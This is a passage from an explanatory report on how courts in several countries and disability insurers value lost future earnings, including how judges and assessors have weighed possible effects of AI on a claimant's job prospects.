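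In *Barto v. Shore Construction* (2015), a trial judge had estimates of an injured seaman's lost earnings that assumed he would have worked until about 55 or until 67. The judge chose "something in the middle" and awarded $300,000. A federal appeals court found no evidence that the seaman would have worked longer than average, so it cut the award to match a working life ending at 55.8, which the defendant's economist had valued at $209,533.

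In *Deperrodil v. Bozovic Marine* (2016), the appeals court upheld an award that assumed an oilfield consultant, injured at 70, would have worked until 75, although his worklife expectancy in the tables was only about two more years. A vocational counsellor had interviewed him twice and studied his medical history, earnings and past work, and dePerrodil testified that he and his wife had agreed he would work until 75. His economist calculated the loss for both ages, and the trial judge chose the later one. The appeals court's opinion mistakenly gives his worklife expectancy as 72 years, when 72 was roughly his expected retirement age under the tables.

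Berg's reply to the review lists the evidence that persuaded judges to go beyond the average: the person's general health, how demanding and how safe the work was, doctors' statements, and sometimes a specific retirement plan. A wish to keep working was rarely enough. In *Parekh v. Argonautica Shipping* (2018), a ship captain's widow said he would have worked until 75, but she had little evidence beyond her own statement, so the judge limited her claim to the average.

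The review's other main group of decisions concerns tables by Gamboa and Gibson, which estimate how much a disability shortens a working life. They use a census survey that asks people yes-or-no questions about their difficulties. Several judges excluded testimony based on the tables because they group very different people together:

- In *Lackey v. Robert Bosch Tool* (2017), an economist conceded that his projection for an injured carpenter might have fitted someone with a broken arm that would heal.
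- In *Toor v. Homegoods* (2018), the plaintiff was a software engineer who had missed no work since his injury and had won a promotion.
- In *Phillips v. Industrial Machine* (1999), the Nebraska Supreme Court agreed that the expert could have given virtually the same opinion about any injured plaintiff.

Other courts accepted the tables. In *Knitowski v. Gundy* (2011), a New Jersey appeals court let a jury hear an expert testify that people with a cognitive disability earn 6.1% less and work 7.1 fewer years. The court held that any weaknesses affected how much the jury should believe him, not whether he could testify.

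Ireland and Slesnick are economists, and Ireland has argued elsewhere that the disability tables have no merit, so they are not neutral reviewers. The rulings they quote are also less consistent than the idea of a null hypothesis suggests. In *Noel v. Inland Dredging* (2018), the judge excluded the disability tables partly because the plaintiff had not shown that they could reliably predict a specific person's working life. The standard tables cannot do that either, but the judge let the economist use one to project 20.87 more years of work, noting that neither side had questioned the standard data.

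### Starting from the person's own record

Some disputes are about the job or pay that a projection starts from. Expert Witness Profiler's *Economics Expert’s Earning Capacity Analysis Admitted* (2026) describes Jason Flores's claim against Accurpress, which made the press that crushed his hand. His economist assumed that he could have worked until 67 as a steel worker, his best-paid job, although he had left that job before the accident. The judge admitted the projection because earning capacity is different from lost wages and because economists commonly make such calculations from actuarial data.

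An older decision, *Boucher v. U.S. Suzuki Motor Corp.* (1996), which Franklin & Prokopik describe, reached the opposite result. An expert assumed that the plaintiff would have worked 40 hours a week all year, with benefits and regular pay rises. But the plaintiff had never had a regular job, whereas Flores had at least done the job that his economist used. A federal appeals court found nothing that would explain a change in the plaintiff's work, such as new skills or family responsibilities, and held that the trial judge should have excluded the testimony. An expert who predicts that AI will change someone's pay can expect to be asked for an explanation too.

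A court can also exclude only part of an expert's opinion. In *Dorman v. Anne Arundel Medical Center* (2018), an economist used data on moderately disabled graduates in general to estimate that a child with a mobility disability from birth would lose 16.9% of his lifetime earnings. The judge accepted that the child would probably lose some income but found that the evidence didn't support such a specific percentage. He let the economist testify only about what a healthy male graduate would earn over a lifetime.

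### A pay cut read off an exposure score

These disputes concerned disability, retirement and work history, so they apply to AI only by analogy. If a vocational expert cut the warehouse worker's desk-job pay by 51% because the average job has that exposure score, the worker's claim would rise to about $716,200.

The step from tasks to pay is the weakest part of this testimony. Only the expert's word connects the two, and *Joiner* allows a judge to reject testimony with such a gap. The expert would also struggle to give an error rate, and the record of Frey and Osborne's probabilities in predicting pay would not help. As in *Phillips*, the expert could give the same percentage for every claimant in the occupation.

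An opposing expert may not be able to check the score either. In *Understanding a Vocational Economics, Inc., Calculation of Lost Earning Capacity*, Ireland and Slesnick went line by line through a projection of $537,547 for an injured factory worker. They could retrace most of the arithmetic, but the firm had not explained how it extracted its figures from the census survey. An exposure score from an AI model is similarly hard to check if the expert does not disclose which model rated the tasks and with what instructions, since the choice of model can change the score so much.

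The best reply is that many economists use these scores, *Pfeifer* accepts rough approximations, and cross-examination can expose the weaknesses. The New Jersey court in *Knitowski* reasoned in much this way. But *Pfeifer* tolerates an imprecise result from a sound method, which does not help an expert who has no method for turning tasks into pay. The 2023 amendment also makes it harder for federal judges to leave that problem to the jury.

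The expert would do better to use the score only as a reason to investigate particular desk jobs, and to base any reduction in projected pay on evidence about earnings. The Swedish study of declining occupations, applied to current employment projections, suggests that the warehouse worker would lose about $15,000 to $25,000 of his desk earnings. A defendant could object that Swedish careers from 1986 to 2013 are a poor guide to the prospects of an American starting out today, but that objection concerns how well a measured effect applies in another country and period.

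### A weighted scenario

An economist might instead give the warehouse worker's four scenarios weights of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% and report a mean loss of $292,000. The arithmetic is sound, but the weights are a problem because Rule 702 requires sufficient facts or data. If the economist chose 30% from general experience, the opinion is *ipse dixit*. Citing Karger and colleagues' survey helps only in part, because the economist would still have to work out what its forecasts of AI's abilities meant for desk pay. Even if the jury heard the opinion, a court that followed the traditional approach might award $235,600, because "no change" is the most likely scenario.

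The economist can reply that courts already accept weighted averages, because the standard calculation multiplies each year's pay by the chance that the person will be working. The Supreme Court also weighted two possible futures for John Rambo, the injured crane operator, although his claim was under a compensation statute.

The defendant can answer that the chances of working come from surveys of what large numbers of people did, while the weights for AI come from opinion. The difference is real, but the defendant's 100% weight on "no change" is also an opinion. A judge who treats past wage growth as the default, as courts treat worklife tables, would still put the burden on the party that wants to depart from it.

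In litigation over contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base, the United States (2026) made a related argument when it asked the court to exclude a plaintiffs' expert. The expert had called the government's projections of veterans' benefits speculative because future events might change them. The government argued that economists routinely project future events from reasonable probabilities, and that listing possible events without saying how likely they are is itself speculation. This is one party's argument and not a ruling, but either side could use it in a dispute about AI, because a witness who says only that AI may transform office work gives the jury no basis for a calculation.

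The economist can also leave out the scenarios with the least support. If the two extreme scenarios are dropped and the other two keep their relative weights, "no change" has 62.5% and a fall in desk pay has 37.5%. The mean is then $288,400, only $3,600 less than before, because the two extremes nearly cancel in this case. Defending them in court would therefore gain the plaintiff very little.

### A sensitivity table

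A sensitivity table shows the loss under several assumptions without saying how likely each one is. This one is for the warehouse worker.

| What the jury finds about pay from year 11 | Loss | Evidence the finding would need |
|---|---|---|
| Both jobs keep pace with average pay | $235,600 | The usual wage data |
| Desk pay is 10% lower | $292,000 | Evidence about the desk jobs open to him |
| Desk pay is 25% lower | $376,500 | The same, plus a reason to expect a large and lasting fall |
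| Desk and warehouse pay are both 25% lower | $200,400 | Evidence about both kinds of work |

The last row addresses an objection a defendant would otherwise raise. Allen and colleagues explain that damages should compare two worlds that differ only in the harmful act and its foreseeable consequences. AI would have arrived whether or not the worker hurt his back, so a table that applied AI's effects only to desk pay might count losses the defendant did not cause. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust damages model because it did not isolate the harm attributable to the only theory of wrongdoing left in the case.

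A table like this is easier to defend as economics because the economist claims only to have done the arithmetic correctly. But it does not show the jury which row to choose, so the defendant can argue that it is unhelpful, or that the $376,500 figure will influence jurors even if no witness supports it. Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude evidence when the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. Jurors might also pick a figure between the rows, as the trial judge did in *Barto*.

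The best reply comes from *Deperrodil*, where the economist calculated the loss for two retirement ages and a vocational counsellor gave evidence for one of them. Allen and colleagues recommend something similar when a plaintiff accuses a defendant of several wrongful acts. Ideally, the damages testimony lets the jury work out the loss for whichever acts it finds unlawful, but they note that ten acts would require more than 1,000 calculations. A table for the warehouse worker should therefore vary only a few assumptions.

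An economist's table of losses could include rows for different lengths of working life. *Ireland-Slesnick Responses* quotes Berg's point that modern worklife tables give medians and percentiles as well as averages, which makes it easy to calculate the loss for a shorter or longer career. The assumptions about AI have no such published distribution, so a vocational expert would have to support each row based on them with evidence, such as interviews with local employers about whether they still hire 35-year-old beginners. If nobody can support a row, the economist should leave it out.

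## Courts that award damages for possible futures

Under the traditional American approach, the warehouse worker's award can jump when the chance of a fall in desk pay passes 50%. Courts in Australia, Canada and England avoid this jump by valuing the chance itself. Claimants there must still prove past facts, such as how a crash happened, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). But nobody can prove what would have happened without an injury, or what will happen in 2045, so judges estimate how likely each possibility is and adjust the award to match.

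The leading Australian case is *Malec v JC Hutton* (1990). Malec caught brucellosis, an infection caught from animals, while working at a meatworks, and later developed a psychiatric illness. A Queensland court found that his bad back would probably have led to a similar illness anyway, and refused him damages from that point on. The High Court of Australia held that the Queensland court was wrong to treat a probable illness as certain. If the back condition had, say, a 70% chance of producing the same illness, he should still receive 30% of the loss. Three of the five judges said courts should ignore a chance only if it is speculative (they suggested under 1%) and treat it as certain only if it is above about 99%.

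The other two judges agreed with the result but thought courts should generally avoid percentages, because estimates of hypothetical events cannot be precise. Australian awards still follow both approaches.

### Vicissitudes and buffers

Australian judges calculate a future loss when they can, then adjust it for vicissitudes, the ordinary risks of life such as sickness and unemployment. In New South Wales the usual deduction is 15%. The High Court pointed out in 1962 that chance can also improve a person's earnings, so the adjustment need not be downward.

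If a defendant asked for a larger deduction because AI makes every job less secure, granting it would often be a mistake in the warehouse worker's case. The judge takes the percentage off the difference between his uninjured and residual earnings, which assumes that the risk reduces both by the same proportion. If AI threatens only the desk job he can still do, his loss grows, and a larger deduction would lower the award when it should rise.

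When the figures are too uncertain to calculate a loss, the court can award a buffer, a lump sum for a future loss that is real but hard to measure. *Malufuka v NRMA* (2026), summarised in Sparke Helmore's *MAD Motor Accidents Division Issue 160*, shows why a court might need one. Malufuka, a 47-year-old traffic controller, badly injured his thumb and wrist in a crash. He returned to work ten months later, and by the hearing he was working up to 90 hours a week in two jobs and earning more than before. Comparing his pay before and after the crash would have shown no loss.

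The assessor at the state's Personal Injury Commission, a tribunal that decides motor accident claims, did not believe the claimant could keep up two full-time jobs. She also expected his condition to get worse and thought he might retire early. She awarded a buffer of A$400,000 for the 18 working years he had left, citing an earlier judgment that describes the task as "an exercise in estimation of possibilities, not proof of probabilities".

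Buffers vary widely. The Personal Injury Commission's *Legal Bulletin No. 249* reports one of A$30,000 for a passenger with a poor work history. The Commission's *Legal Bulletin No. 271* (2026) reports an award of A$605,038.09 to a self-employed painter. The assessor could calculate this award instead of setting a buffer, having found that the painter could not work at all for three more years and would then have 20% of his capacity.

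An assessor may award a buffer instead of a calculated sum even when both sides present expert evidence. Insurance Business' *Hidden second job trims claimant's bid in $811K GIO motor payout* describes a claim by a consultant, Tiwari, whose vocational expert projected a career ending as a chief strategy officer. The insurer's expert called that path "idealised" and used a salary guide to argue that Tiwari would not have risen above a middle-level role. The assessor preferred the insurer's expert, partly because the other report contained factual errors, but still awarded a buffer of A$377,000.

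### Duong v NRMA

In August 2026 Philip Carr, an assessor at the same Commission, mentioned AI among his reasons for awarding a buffer. The magazine Information Age describes the case, *Duong v NRMA*, as reportedly the first of its kind. The claimant, Andrew Duong, resembles the warehouse worker more closely than anyone in the American cases does.

Duong was 32 when he was injured in a head-on collision on his way to work in April 2023. He worked about 70 hours a week in two warehouse jobs, one with the supermarket chain Aldi and one with a delivery company. Aldi ended his employment in February 2024 because of his injuries. The delivery company gave him light duties and then, after wrist surgery that mostly failed, an operations job "all done on the computer". A second operation also appears to have failed, and in December 2025 his hours fell to 25 a week. Even with a special mouse, his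 wrist hurts after half an hour of continuous use.

Carr assessed the damages at A$950,000, including a "significant buffer" of A$400,000 for future loss of earning capacity. According to International Business Times' *AI Job Disruption Risk Factored Into $950,000 Injury Payout* (2026), he found Duong had 33 working years left. Carr thought if Duong lost his current job, he would probably earn less or fail to find suitable work. He also took into account "the uncertainty of any occupation in today's workforce", particularly "the advent of artificial intelligence and its workplace challenges". He did not say how much of the A$400,000 was for AI.

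The amount added for AI, if any, cannot be worked out from the total. At the 5% discount rate that New South Wales law sets for these claims, A$400,000 is worth about A$25,000 a year for 33 years. At an assumed A$30 an hour after tax, that would cover only 16 of the 45 hours of work a week that Duong had lost. The buffer could therefore be a cautious estimate of his lost hours with nothing added for AI, or a much lower estimate with a large addition. Malufuka's buffer, from the same month, was also A$400,000, and Sparke Helmore's summary does not list AI among the reasons for it. Over his 18 years, it comes to about A$34,200 a year at the same discount rate.

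Carr seems to have relied on general knowledge about AI, since Information Age's account mentions no expert on AI or the labour market. It describes a dispute about the buffer and Duong's capacity to work. The insurer's lawyers questioned Duong forcefully, and Carr found him credible. An insurer facing similar reasoning could ask for evidence that AI threatens the particular job, and for an explanation of why the injury makes that threat greater.

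The weak point in the reasoning, at least as the two publications report it, is that it needs an explanation. If "any occupation" is uncertain, so were Duong's warehouse jobs. If pay fell by the same percentage in both jobs, the loss would shrink, as in the warehouse worker's case. Uncertainty that affects everyone equally is no reason to increase an award, and may be a reason to reduce it.

One way to repair the argument is to say that the injury moved Duong into work that AI is more likely to affect. Information Age cites Australian government research that puts warehousing and transport among the jobs best protected from AI automation, and data entry, record-keeping and accounting among the most vulnerable. But this evidence covers only part of his 33 years, and robots may change warehouses too in that time. A separate government report in July 2026 found no broad upheaval in the Australian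 labour market from generative AI so far.

AI can also raise a claim because losing a job costs an injured person more. International Business Times suggests something similar, that disruption could fall harder on a worker who needs accommodations, though this is the newspaper's own explanation and not a quotation from Carr. Suppose AI causes every worker to lose one extra job over a career. Someone who would have earned A$60,000 a year uninjured finds new work in three months and loses A$15,000. The same person, injured and earning A$40,000 a year, takes a year to find work because few employers will offer 25 hours a week with frequent breaks, and loses A$40,000. The claim rises by A$25,000 even though AI causes one extra job loss in either case.

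This second argument suits Duong's facts better because it depends on his wrist, his hours and his reliance on one employer, and Carr had evidence about all three. The insurer could have replied that Duong had studied information technology after leaving school, though he said he did so out of interest and not for a career. It could also have pointed out that he agreed computer jobs would not require him to raise his arms above his shoulders, and that AI might help him, for instance if better dictation software reduced his need for a mouse. An assessor could have weighed these points and given a figure for the extra cost of losing his job.

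### British Columbia's three steps

Canadian courts compensate a future loss if it is a real and substantial possibility and not mere speculation. This standard is lower than the balance of probabilities, so a chance well below 50% can count. Justice Mayer (2025), in *King v. Karpenko*, applied the three steps that British Columbia's Court of Appeal had set out in *Rab v. Prescott* (2021):

1. Does the evidence disclose a potential future event that could lead to a loss of capacity?
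2. Is there a real and substantial possibility of a future loss of earnings?
3. What is that possible loss worth, given how likely it is?

Andriy Karpenko had been a senior police and military officer in Ukraine. After moving to Canada, he ran a small construction company, volunteered as an auxiliary police officer and applied to several police forces. In 2014 another car hit his from behind and left him with chronic pain. The trial judge put the chance that he would otherwise have joined the police at 20%. An economist had valued the loss of a police career, with construction work on days off, at C$1,613,060. Twenty percent of that is C$322,612, and the judge awarded C$300,000 for future loss.

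The Court of Appeal rejected the 20% figure because the evidence did not support any real chance, not because 20% was too small to count. No police force had given evidence that it would have hired Karpenko, and he had said he would not start at the bottom or accept a remote posting. The court called the finding speculative and replaced the award with C$164,500, for a loss of C$15,000 a year in construction work until he turned 65.

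An AI forecast could fail in the same way. A claimant might cite Karger and colleagues' survey, in which economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance, but he would still need evidence connecting that progress to the jobs open to him. A vocational expert's interviews with local employers would do more to establish that connection than a precise percentage from a survey about the whole economy.

In *Travis v. Johnston* (2026), an information technology worker claimed C$312,000 for loss of future earning capacity and received nothing under that heading. Carolino (2026) reports in *BC Court of Appeal upholds denial of claim for lost future earnings* that a 2017 collision had left him with monthly headaches and chronic neck and back pain, and that he could not do computer work in one position for more than an hour. His claim failed at the first two steps. The trial judge found that simple accommodations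 were enough to manage his limitations. He worked from home, his employer had no known plan to change that, and his career was stable and improving. He argued on appeal that the judge had demanded certainty, but the Court of Appeal held that she had considered the future possibilities he raised and found them insufficient.

Travis and Duong both had trouble using a computer for long periods, but Travis received nothing for future losses and Duong received A$400,000. The facts probably explain most of the difference. Duong had lost a job, most of his hours and the use of a healthy wrist, while Travis had lost only C$2,400 in pay by the time of the trial. But the legal tests may matter too. If Travis had argued only that AI makes every occupation uncertain, a British Columbia judge could have replied that this was not an event in which his neck would cause him a loss. He would have done better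 with evidence that his employer was replacing his team, and that other employers would not let him work from home or take breaks.

Judges in British Columbia have accepted a threat to a plaintiff's particular job as grounds for finding a possible future loss. BC Injury Law's *Diminished earning capacity* quotes a judgment in which the trial judge found a real and substantial possibility of loss because the plaintiff's accommodating employer might retire and sell the business, or cut the plaintiff's pay to match his hours. An employer that might automate a job poses much the same risk.

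The third step can be less rigorous than the first two. When a loss is hard to calculate, judges in British Columbia can treat earning capacity as an asset that the injury has damaged. In *Pallos* (1995), which Mayer quotes, the Court of Appeal listed three ways of valuing the damage, which it said "seem equally arbitrary": assume a minimum yearly loss for the remaining years of work, award one or more years' whole income, or take a small percentage of income every year. Someone who earns C$60,000 and has 20 years of work left would receive C$60,000 for one year's income, C$120,000 for two, or about C$51,500 for 5% of income each year at the province's 1.5% discount rate.

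### The Ogden Tables

English judges have also valued chances for decades. In *Doyle v Wallace* (1998), a woman had a 50% chance of becoming a drama teacher and would otherwise have done clerical work, so the court based her award on earnings halfway between the two. In *Langford v Hebran* (2001), the Court of Appeal assigned a percentage chance to each level of success a young kickboxer might have reached. Weighting scenarios uses the same technique, but the judges could draw on his fight record, and there is no similar record for AI.

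For most claims, English lawyers start from the Ogden Tables, which the Government Actuary's Department prepares with a working party of lawyers, actuaries and other experts. The tables give a multiplier, similar to the annuity factor in American calculations, that depends on the claimant's age and sex, the planned retirement age and the discount rate. This multiplier already allows for the risk of death. The lawyer then multiplies it by a reduction factor for time out of work, based on the claimant's age, sex and education, whether they had a job, and whether they are disabled.

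The factor for disability often matters most. Suppose the warehouse worker earned £50,000 and can now earn £40,000, and that the multiplier to a retirement age of 68 is 30. As an illustration, take factors of 0.90 for a man without a disability and 0.50 for a man with one:

- Uninjured earnings: £50,000 × 30 × 0.90 = £1,350,000
- Residual earnings: £40,000 × 30 × 0.50 = £600,000
- Loss: £750,000

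If his back injury did not count as a disability, both calculations would use 0.90 and his loss would be £270,000. The gap is large because people with disabilities in the surveys behind the factors spend much less of their lives in work. The group is very mixed, so judges sometimes choose a factor between the two for a mild disability.

The disability factor therefore already includes much of the disadvantage that Carr described, because it reflects how hard injured people have found it to get and keep jobs. An English judge who used it and then added a sum because AI would make job searches harder might compensate the claimant twice. The added sum would be justified only if AI widened the gap between disabled and other workers.

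The tables have no factor for occupation. Earlier editions adjusted for it, but the research behind the present approach found that occupation, industry and region made little difference once education was known. That conclusion was reasonable from past data, but it may become less reliable if AI affects clerks and electricians with similar qualifications very differently. Victoria Wass, an economist who helped develop the factors, re-estimated them with Şahin in 2026. Newer data can correct an outdated factor, but they are still records of past careers.

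In most English cases the parties cannot dispute the discount rate, because the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, sets it. Since January 2025 it has been 0.5% a year after inflation, up from −0.25%. The change reduced the present value of 33 years of equal annual losses by about 12%. If AI raised interest rates, awards would not reflect it until the Lord Chancellor next changed the discount rate. The law requires a review at least every five years.

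### Smith v Manchester and Blamire awards

A multiplier does not suit every kind of loss. In *Smith v Manchester Corporation* (1974), a cleaner in an old people's home injured her shoulder but kept her job at the same pay. The Court of Appeal awarded her £1,000 for the disadvantage she would face if she ever had to look for other work. In *Moeliker v Reyrolle* (1977), the same court explained how to value this disadvantage. The judge first asks whether there is a real risk that the claimant will lose the present job before retirement. If so, the judge estimates the present value of that risk, considering how likely the loss is, when it might happen, and how hard it would be for the claimant to find another job.

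AI fits this test well because it can increase the risk of losing the job, while the injury makes it harder to find a new one. Duong's case could have followed the same steps. But the awards are often small, commonly between six months' and two years' pay. They might be too low if a whole occupation shrank, since the claimant would be looking for a new kind of work, not just a new employer.

A Blamire award is a broad lump sum for future loss of earnings, used when there are too many unknowns to calculate the loss with a multiplier. In *Blamire v South Cumbria Health Authority* (1993), a nurse with a back injury received £25,000 for future loss because the judge could not say what she would have earned or what she could still earn. Claimants usually prefer the multiplier because it tends to produce a larger award. In *Billett v Ministry of Defence* (2015), a lorry driver had a cold injury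 to his feet from his time as a soldier, but it caused him little difficulty at work. The trial judge awarded about £99,000 using an adjusted Ogden factor, and the Court of Appeal replaced this with a Smith v Manchester award of £45,000.

Uncertainty alone does not justify abandoning a calculation. In *Bullock v Atlas Ward Structures* (2008), the Court of Appeal said that judges should be slow to use the broad approach unless they have no real alternative. A defendant could cite this if a claimant asked for an unexplained sum for AI, as could a claimant if a judge replaced a large calculated loss with a small round figure because AI had made the future unclear.

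### A 10% chance that an occupation disappears

Suppose the warehouse worker persuades a court that his desk occupation has a 10% chance of disappearing after ten years. His next best job would pay $30,000 instead of $40,000. He would otherwise work to 67. The table ignores deductions for death and unemployment.

| Where | Discount rate | Loss if nothing changes | Extra loss if the occupation disappears | Value of a 10% chance |
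|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 5% | $158,000 | $80,800 | $8,100 |
| British Columbia | 1.5% | $252,700 | $160,400 | $16,000 |
| England and Wales | 0.5% | $295,000 | $197,700 | $19,800 |

All three would apply the same principle, but the English figure is more than twice the Australian one because the New South Wales discount rate greatly reduces losses that begin ten years from now. If no other job were open to him, each figure in the last column would be four times as large. An American court following the traditional approach would add nothing in either case, because the event is unlikely.

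Courts in these places might depart from the table. A New South Wales assessor could include the risk in a buffer without valuing it separately. A British Columbia judge would award nothing for a 10% chance without evidence about the desk jobs open to the plaintiff. An English judge who chose a Smith v Manchester award of one year's pay would give him $40,000, about twice the value of the chance.

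The defendant could also argue that the plaintiff's old warehouse occupation has a 10% chance of disappearing. If the plaintiff could then have taken the $40,000 desk job even without the injury, his loss would fall by $10,000 a year from year 11. The two chances would cancel exactly, so a court that values one has to consider the other.

### Whether lump sums hide the reasoning

Critics of buffers and similar awards can point to *Karpenko*. The trial judge seems to have assumed a loss of C$20,000 a year without explaining where the figure came from. Mayer could not tell how much of that figure was for construction and how much was for the police career that the Court of Appeal had rejected, so the court had to set the whole award aside and assess it again. A similar problem would arise if an appeal court decided that Carr should not have considered AI, because the court could not subtract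 AI's share from the A$400,000.

An unexplained adjustment can also lower an award unfairly. According to Mondaq's *Lumping together past and future income loss awards*, the British Columbia Court of Appeal found in *Lewis v. Gibeau* (2025) that a trial judge had relied on "free-floating negative contingencies" without working out how they affected the plaintiff's loss. A deduction made because "AI may change everything" could be criticized for the same reason. It might also count the same risk twice if the judge had already deducted 15% for vicissitudes.

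There is also a case for awarding a round figure. Assigning a 10% chance without good evidence does not make an award more accurate, as two of the judges in *Malec* recognised. Weighted scenarios have the same weakness, and experts are expensive, which matters when the disputed sum is A$30,000. A round figure may also reflect how little anyone knows better than an award calculated to the last cent.

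But a judge can give reasons without being precise. Under New South Wales's motor accident law, an assessor who awards damages for future economic loss must state the assumptions behind the award and the percentage used to adjust it, although courts have allowed buffers under similar rules. A short calculation could show AI's effect separately. Suppose someone like Duong has a 30% chance of losing an accommodated job after ten years, and would then earn A$20,000 a year less until he retired. At a 5% discount rate, that risk is worth about A$49,700 today. If the assessor thinks AI raises the chance to 40%, the increase adds about A$16,600. Both percentages are judgments, but the insurer can challenge them, an appeal court can change one without discarding the rest, and another assessor can see whether the next claimant's situation is different.

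## How insurers price and pay for lost earnings

Insurers pay for much of the income that people lose through illness and injury. A liability insurer pays the damages that a court awards against its customer, so its payment depends on the court's forecast of the claimant's earnings. A disability insurer must make its own forecast, because it promises a future income before the customer becomes ill.

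### What a disability policy promises

Disability income insurance pays a regular benefit to someone who cannot work because of illness or injury. Under a typical American group policy, which an employer buys for its staff, payments start after three to six months, replace about 60% of previous pay, and can last until retirement age. Insurers leave part of the loss uncovered so that people gain financially by going back to work.

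Own-occupation cover pays when the insured cannot do their own occupation, even if they could do another. Any-occupation cover pays only when they cannot do any job that suits their education, training and experience. Many group policies switch from the first definition to the second after two years. Some individual policies, sold mostly to doctors and other professionals, keep the own-occupation definition throughout, so a surgeon with a hand tremor could teach for a salary and still draw the full benefit.

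When a claim begins, the insurer sets aside a reserve:

Reserve = sum over future years *t* of (benefit × chance that the claim is still open) ÷ (1 + *i*)ᵗ

Suppose a 45-year-old translator who earned $60,000 qualifies for $36,000 a year until she is 65. If 20% of claimants recover or die each year and the insurer earns 4% on its investments, it needs to set aside about $155,200 on the day the claim starts. If only 15% do, it needs about $193,600. Real recovery rates are highest in the first years and then fall, so insurers use tables in which the rates vary with how long a claim has lasted.

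The premium depends on the reserve and on the rate of new claims. If five in every thousand insured people make a claim like hers each year, the insurer must collect about $776 a year from each insured person, before expenses.

### A translator whose occupation shrinks

Suppose the translator's impairment is moderate. A nerve condition limits her to half her usual hours at a screen, so her earnings fall from $60,000 to $30,000. Her clients then start using AI for first drafts, and translators' rates fall by 40%. She now earns $18,000, while a healthy full-time translator earns $36,000.

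Many policies pay a partial benefit in proportion to the fall in earnings since before the illness. Suppose a translator's illness halves what she can earn at any given rate, while translation rates fall by 40%. Her earnings fall by 70%, so she would receive 70% of a full benefit of $36,000, or $25,200. The illness alone would justify only $18,000. The other $7,200 compensates her for the fall in rates, which would have reduced her earnings even if she had stayed healthy. The insurer could exclude that amount by comparing her earnings with what healthy translators earn now, if the policy allowed it.

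A change in the work also makes it harder to say which occupation is her own. Insurers generally look at the occupation a person had when the disability began, and many group policies define it by how employers across the country organise the work. Her own occupation is writing translations if she fell ill before her clients changed their methods, but it may be correcting AI drafts if she fell ill afterwards. Someone who can't type for long might be able to do the second job but not the first, so an insurer that judged an old claim by the new duties could stop the benefit even though her health had not improved.

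After two years, an insurer applying an any-occupation test might consider whether she could work as a receptionist at a language school. The insurer would usually assess whether she is able to do the job, not whether anyone would hire her. However, some policies count only jobs that pay a minimum share of previous earnings. If the minimum were 60%, or $36,000, and receptionists' pay fell from $38,000 to $34,000, the fall in pay alone would qualify her for benefits.

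The American public programme, Social Security Disability Insurance, is stricter. Under its statute, officials must disregard whether a claimant would be hired. In *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), Pauline Thomas had claimed benefits for heart disease and other conditions after her employer eliminated her job as an elevator operator. Officials found that she could still operate an elevator. She argued that the occupation hardly existed any more, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that officials did not have to check whether it did. On that reasoning, a translator who could still translate would not qualify for benefits even if nobody employed translators.

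### More claims when jobs are scarce

Despite these rules, disability claims rise when work is harder to find. Many people work with a bad back or depression for as long as they have a job that suits them, and claim when they lose it. Someone who is already claiming may also have no job to go back to.

Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2021) estimated that the Great Recession led to nearly a million applications for Social Security disability benefits that people would not otherwise have made. About 42% succeeded, adding more than 400,000 people to the programme, or 8.9% of everyone who joined between 2008 and 2012. The additional applicants had less severe impairments than average. Few people leave the programme for work in any year, so the cost of those claims lasted well beyond the recession.

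Other evidence comes from more local shocks. Black, Daniel and Sanders (2002) studied the boom and bust in American coal mining and found that a 10% fall in a county's earnings raised disability insurance payments by 3% to 4%. In Norway, Rege, Telle and Votruba (2009) found that workers whose plants closed between 1993 and 1998 were about 28% more likely to be drawing a disability pension in 1999 than similar workers whose plants had not shrunk.

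Private insurers publish much less about their claims, and these percentages may not apply to them. Their customers usually earn more, and group cover normally ends with the job, which gives an employee with a health problem a reason to claim before a layoff. Benefits based on past pay also become more attractive as pay in an occupation falls. When translators earned $60,000, the full benefit of $36,000 replaced 60% of their pay. After the 40% fall in rates, it equals a healthy translator's pay, so a claimant gains no income by recovering and returning to the profession.

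When new claims rise and recoveries fall, their effects on cost multiply. If new claims rose by a quarter and the share of claimants leaving the benefit rolls each year fell from 20% to 15%, the yearly cost per insured person would rise from $776 to $1,210, or by 56%. These figures are illustrative because none of the studies above measured the effect of AI. A decline caused by AI might also last longer than a recession.

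### Why a larger insurer is no safer

Selling more policies makes an insurer's costs more predictable only if customers fall ill independently of one another. A labour market shock removes most of this benefit because it can raise many customers' claims at once. In the table, 0.5% of customers claim in an ordinary year, and the last column adds a 10% chance that this rate doubles for everyone at the same time.

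| People insured | Typical error in forecast claims, no common shock | Typical error with a possible common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4% | 27% |

An insurer's typical error is the standard deviation of its total claims as a share of expected claims. Having a hundred times as many customers cuts this error to a tenth, but growth barely reduces it when a common shock can affect many customers at once.

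An insurer needs capital for a bad year as well as reserves for an average one. It must also add to its reserves on existing claims as soon as it expects fewer claimants to recover. It can pay a reinsurer (an insurer of insurers) to take some of the risk, but the reinsurer may face the same shock through its other clients. Spreading policies across occupations helps only if AI affects those occupations differently.

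The contract determines whether the insurer can raise its prices. Employers usually renew group cover every few years, so the insurer can charge more at the next renewal. Some individual policies fix the premium until retirement, so an insurer that underestimated the risk when it sold them must bear the loss.

In 2019 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers, reported that life insurers had lost about A$3.4 billion over five years on disability cover sold to individuals. It blamed generous terms and weak pricing more than the labour market. It imposed extra capital requirements and told insurers to stop selling "agreed value" policies, which based the benefit on an income fixed at the start of the policy. In a shrinking occupation, these policies can pay claimants more than their healthy colleagues earn.

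Swiss Re's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) predicts that AI will reduce risks in some sectors and create them in others, so demand for insurance may shift rather than grow everywhere. It concludes that insurers will have to choose and balance their risks more carefully, and warns that reliance on a few cloud and AI providers could cause many losses at once. The warning concerns business insurance, but disability insurers could face a similar concentration of losses among office workers. They have traditionally charged those workers less than manual workers because offices are physically safer and people can do desk work with many kinds of impairment. If AI made desk work scarce, office workers could become one of the more expensive groups to insure.

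An insurer could write policies that exclude losses caused by the market, for example by measuring earnings against those of healthy colleagues. The customer would then need other protection against a declining occupation, such as the livelihood insurance that Shiller proposed.

### One payment or many

Once a liability insurer has paid a lump sum, later changes in wages don't affect what it owes. The claimant bears that risk and has to invest the money and make it last. Periodical payments, which English courts can order for future losses, transfer much of the risk to the defendant or its insurer.

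| What turns out differently from the forecast | Who bears it under a lump sum | Who bears it under payments linked to a wage index |
|---|---|---|
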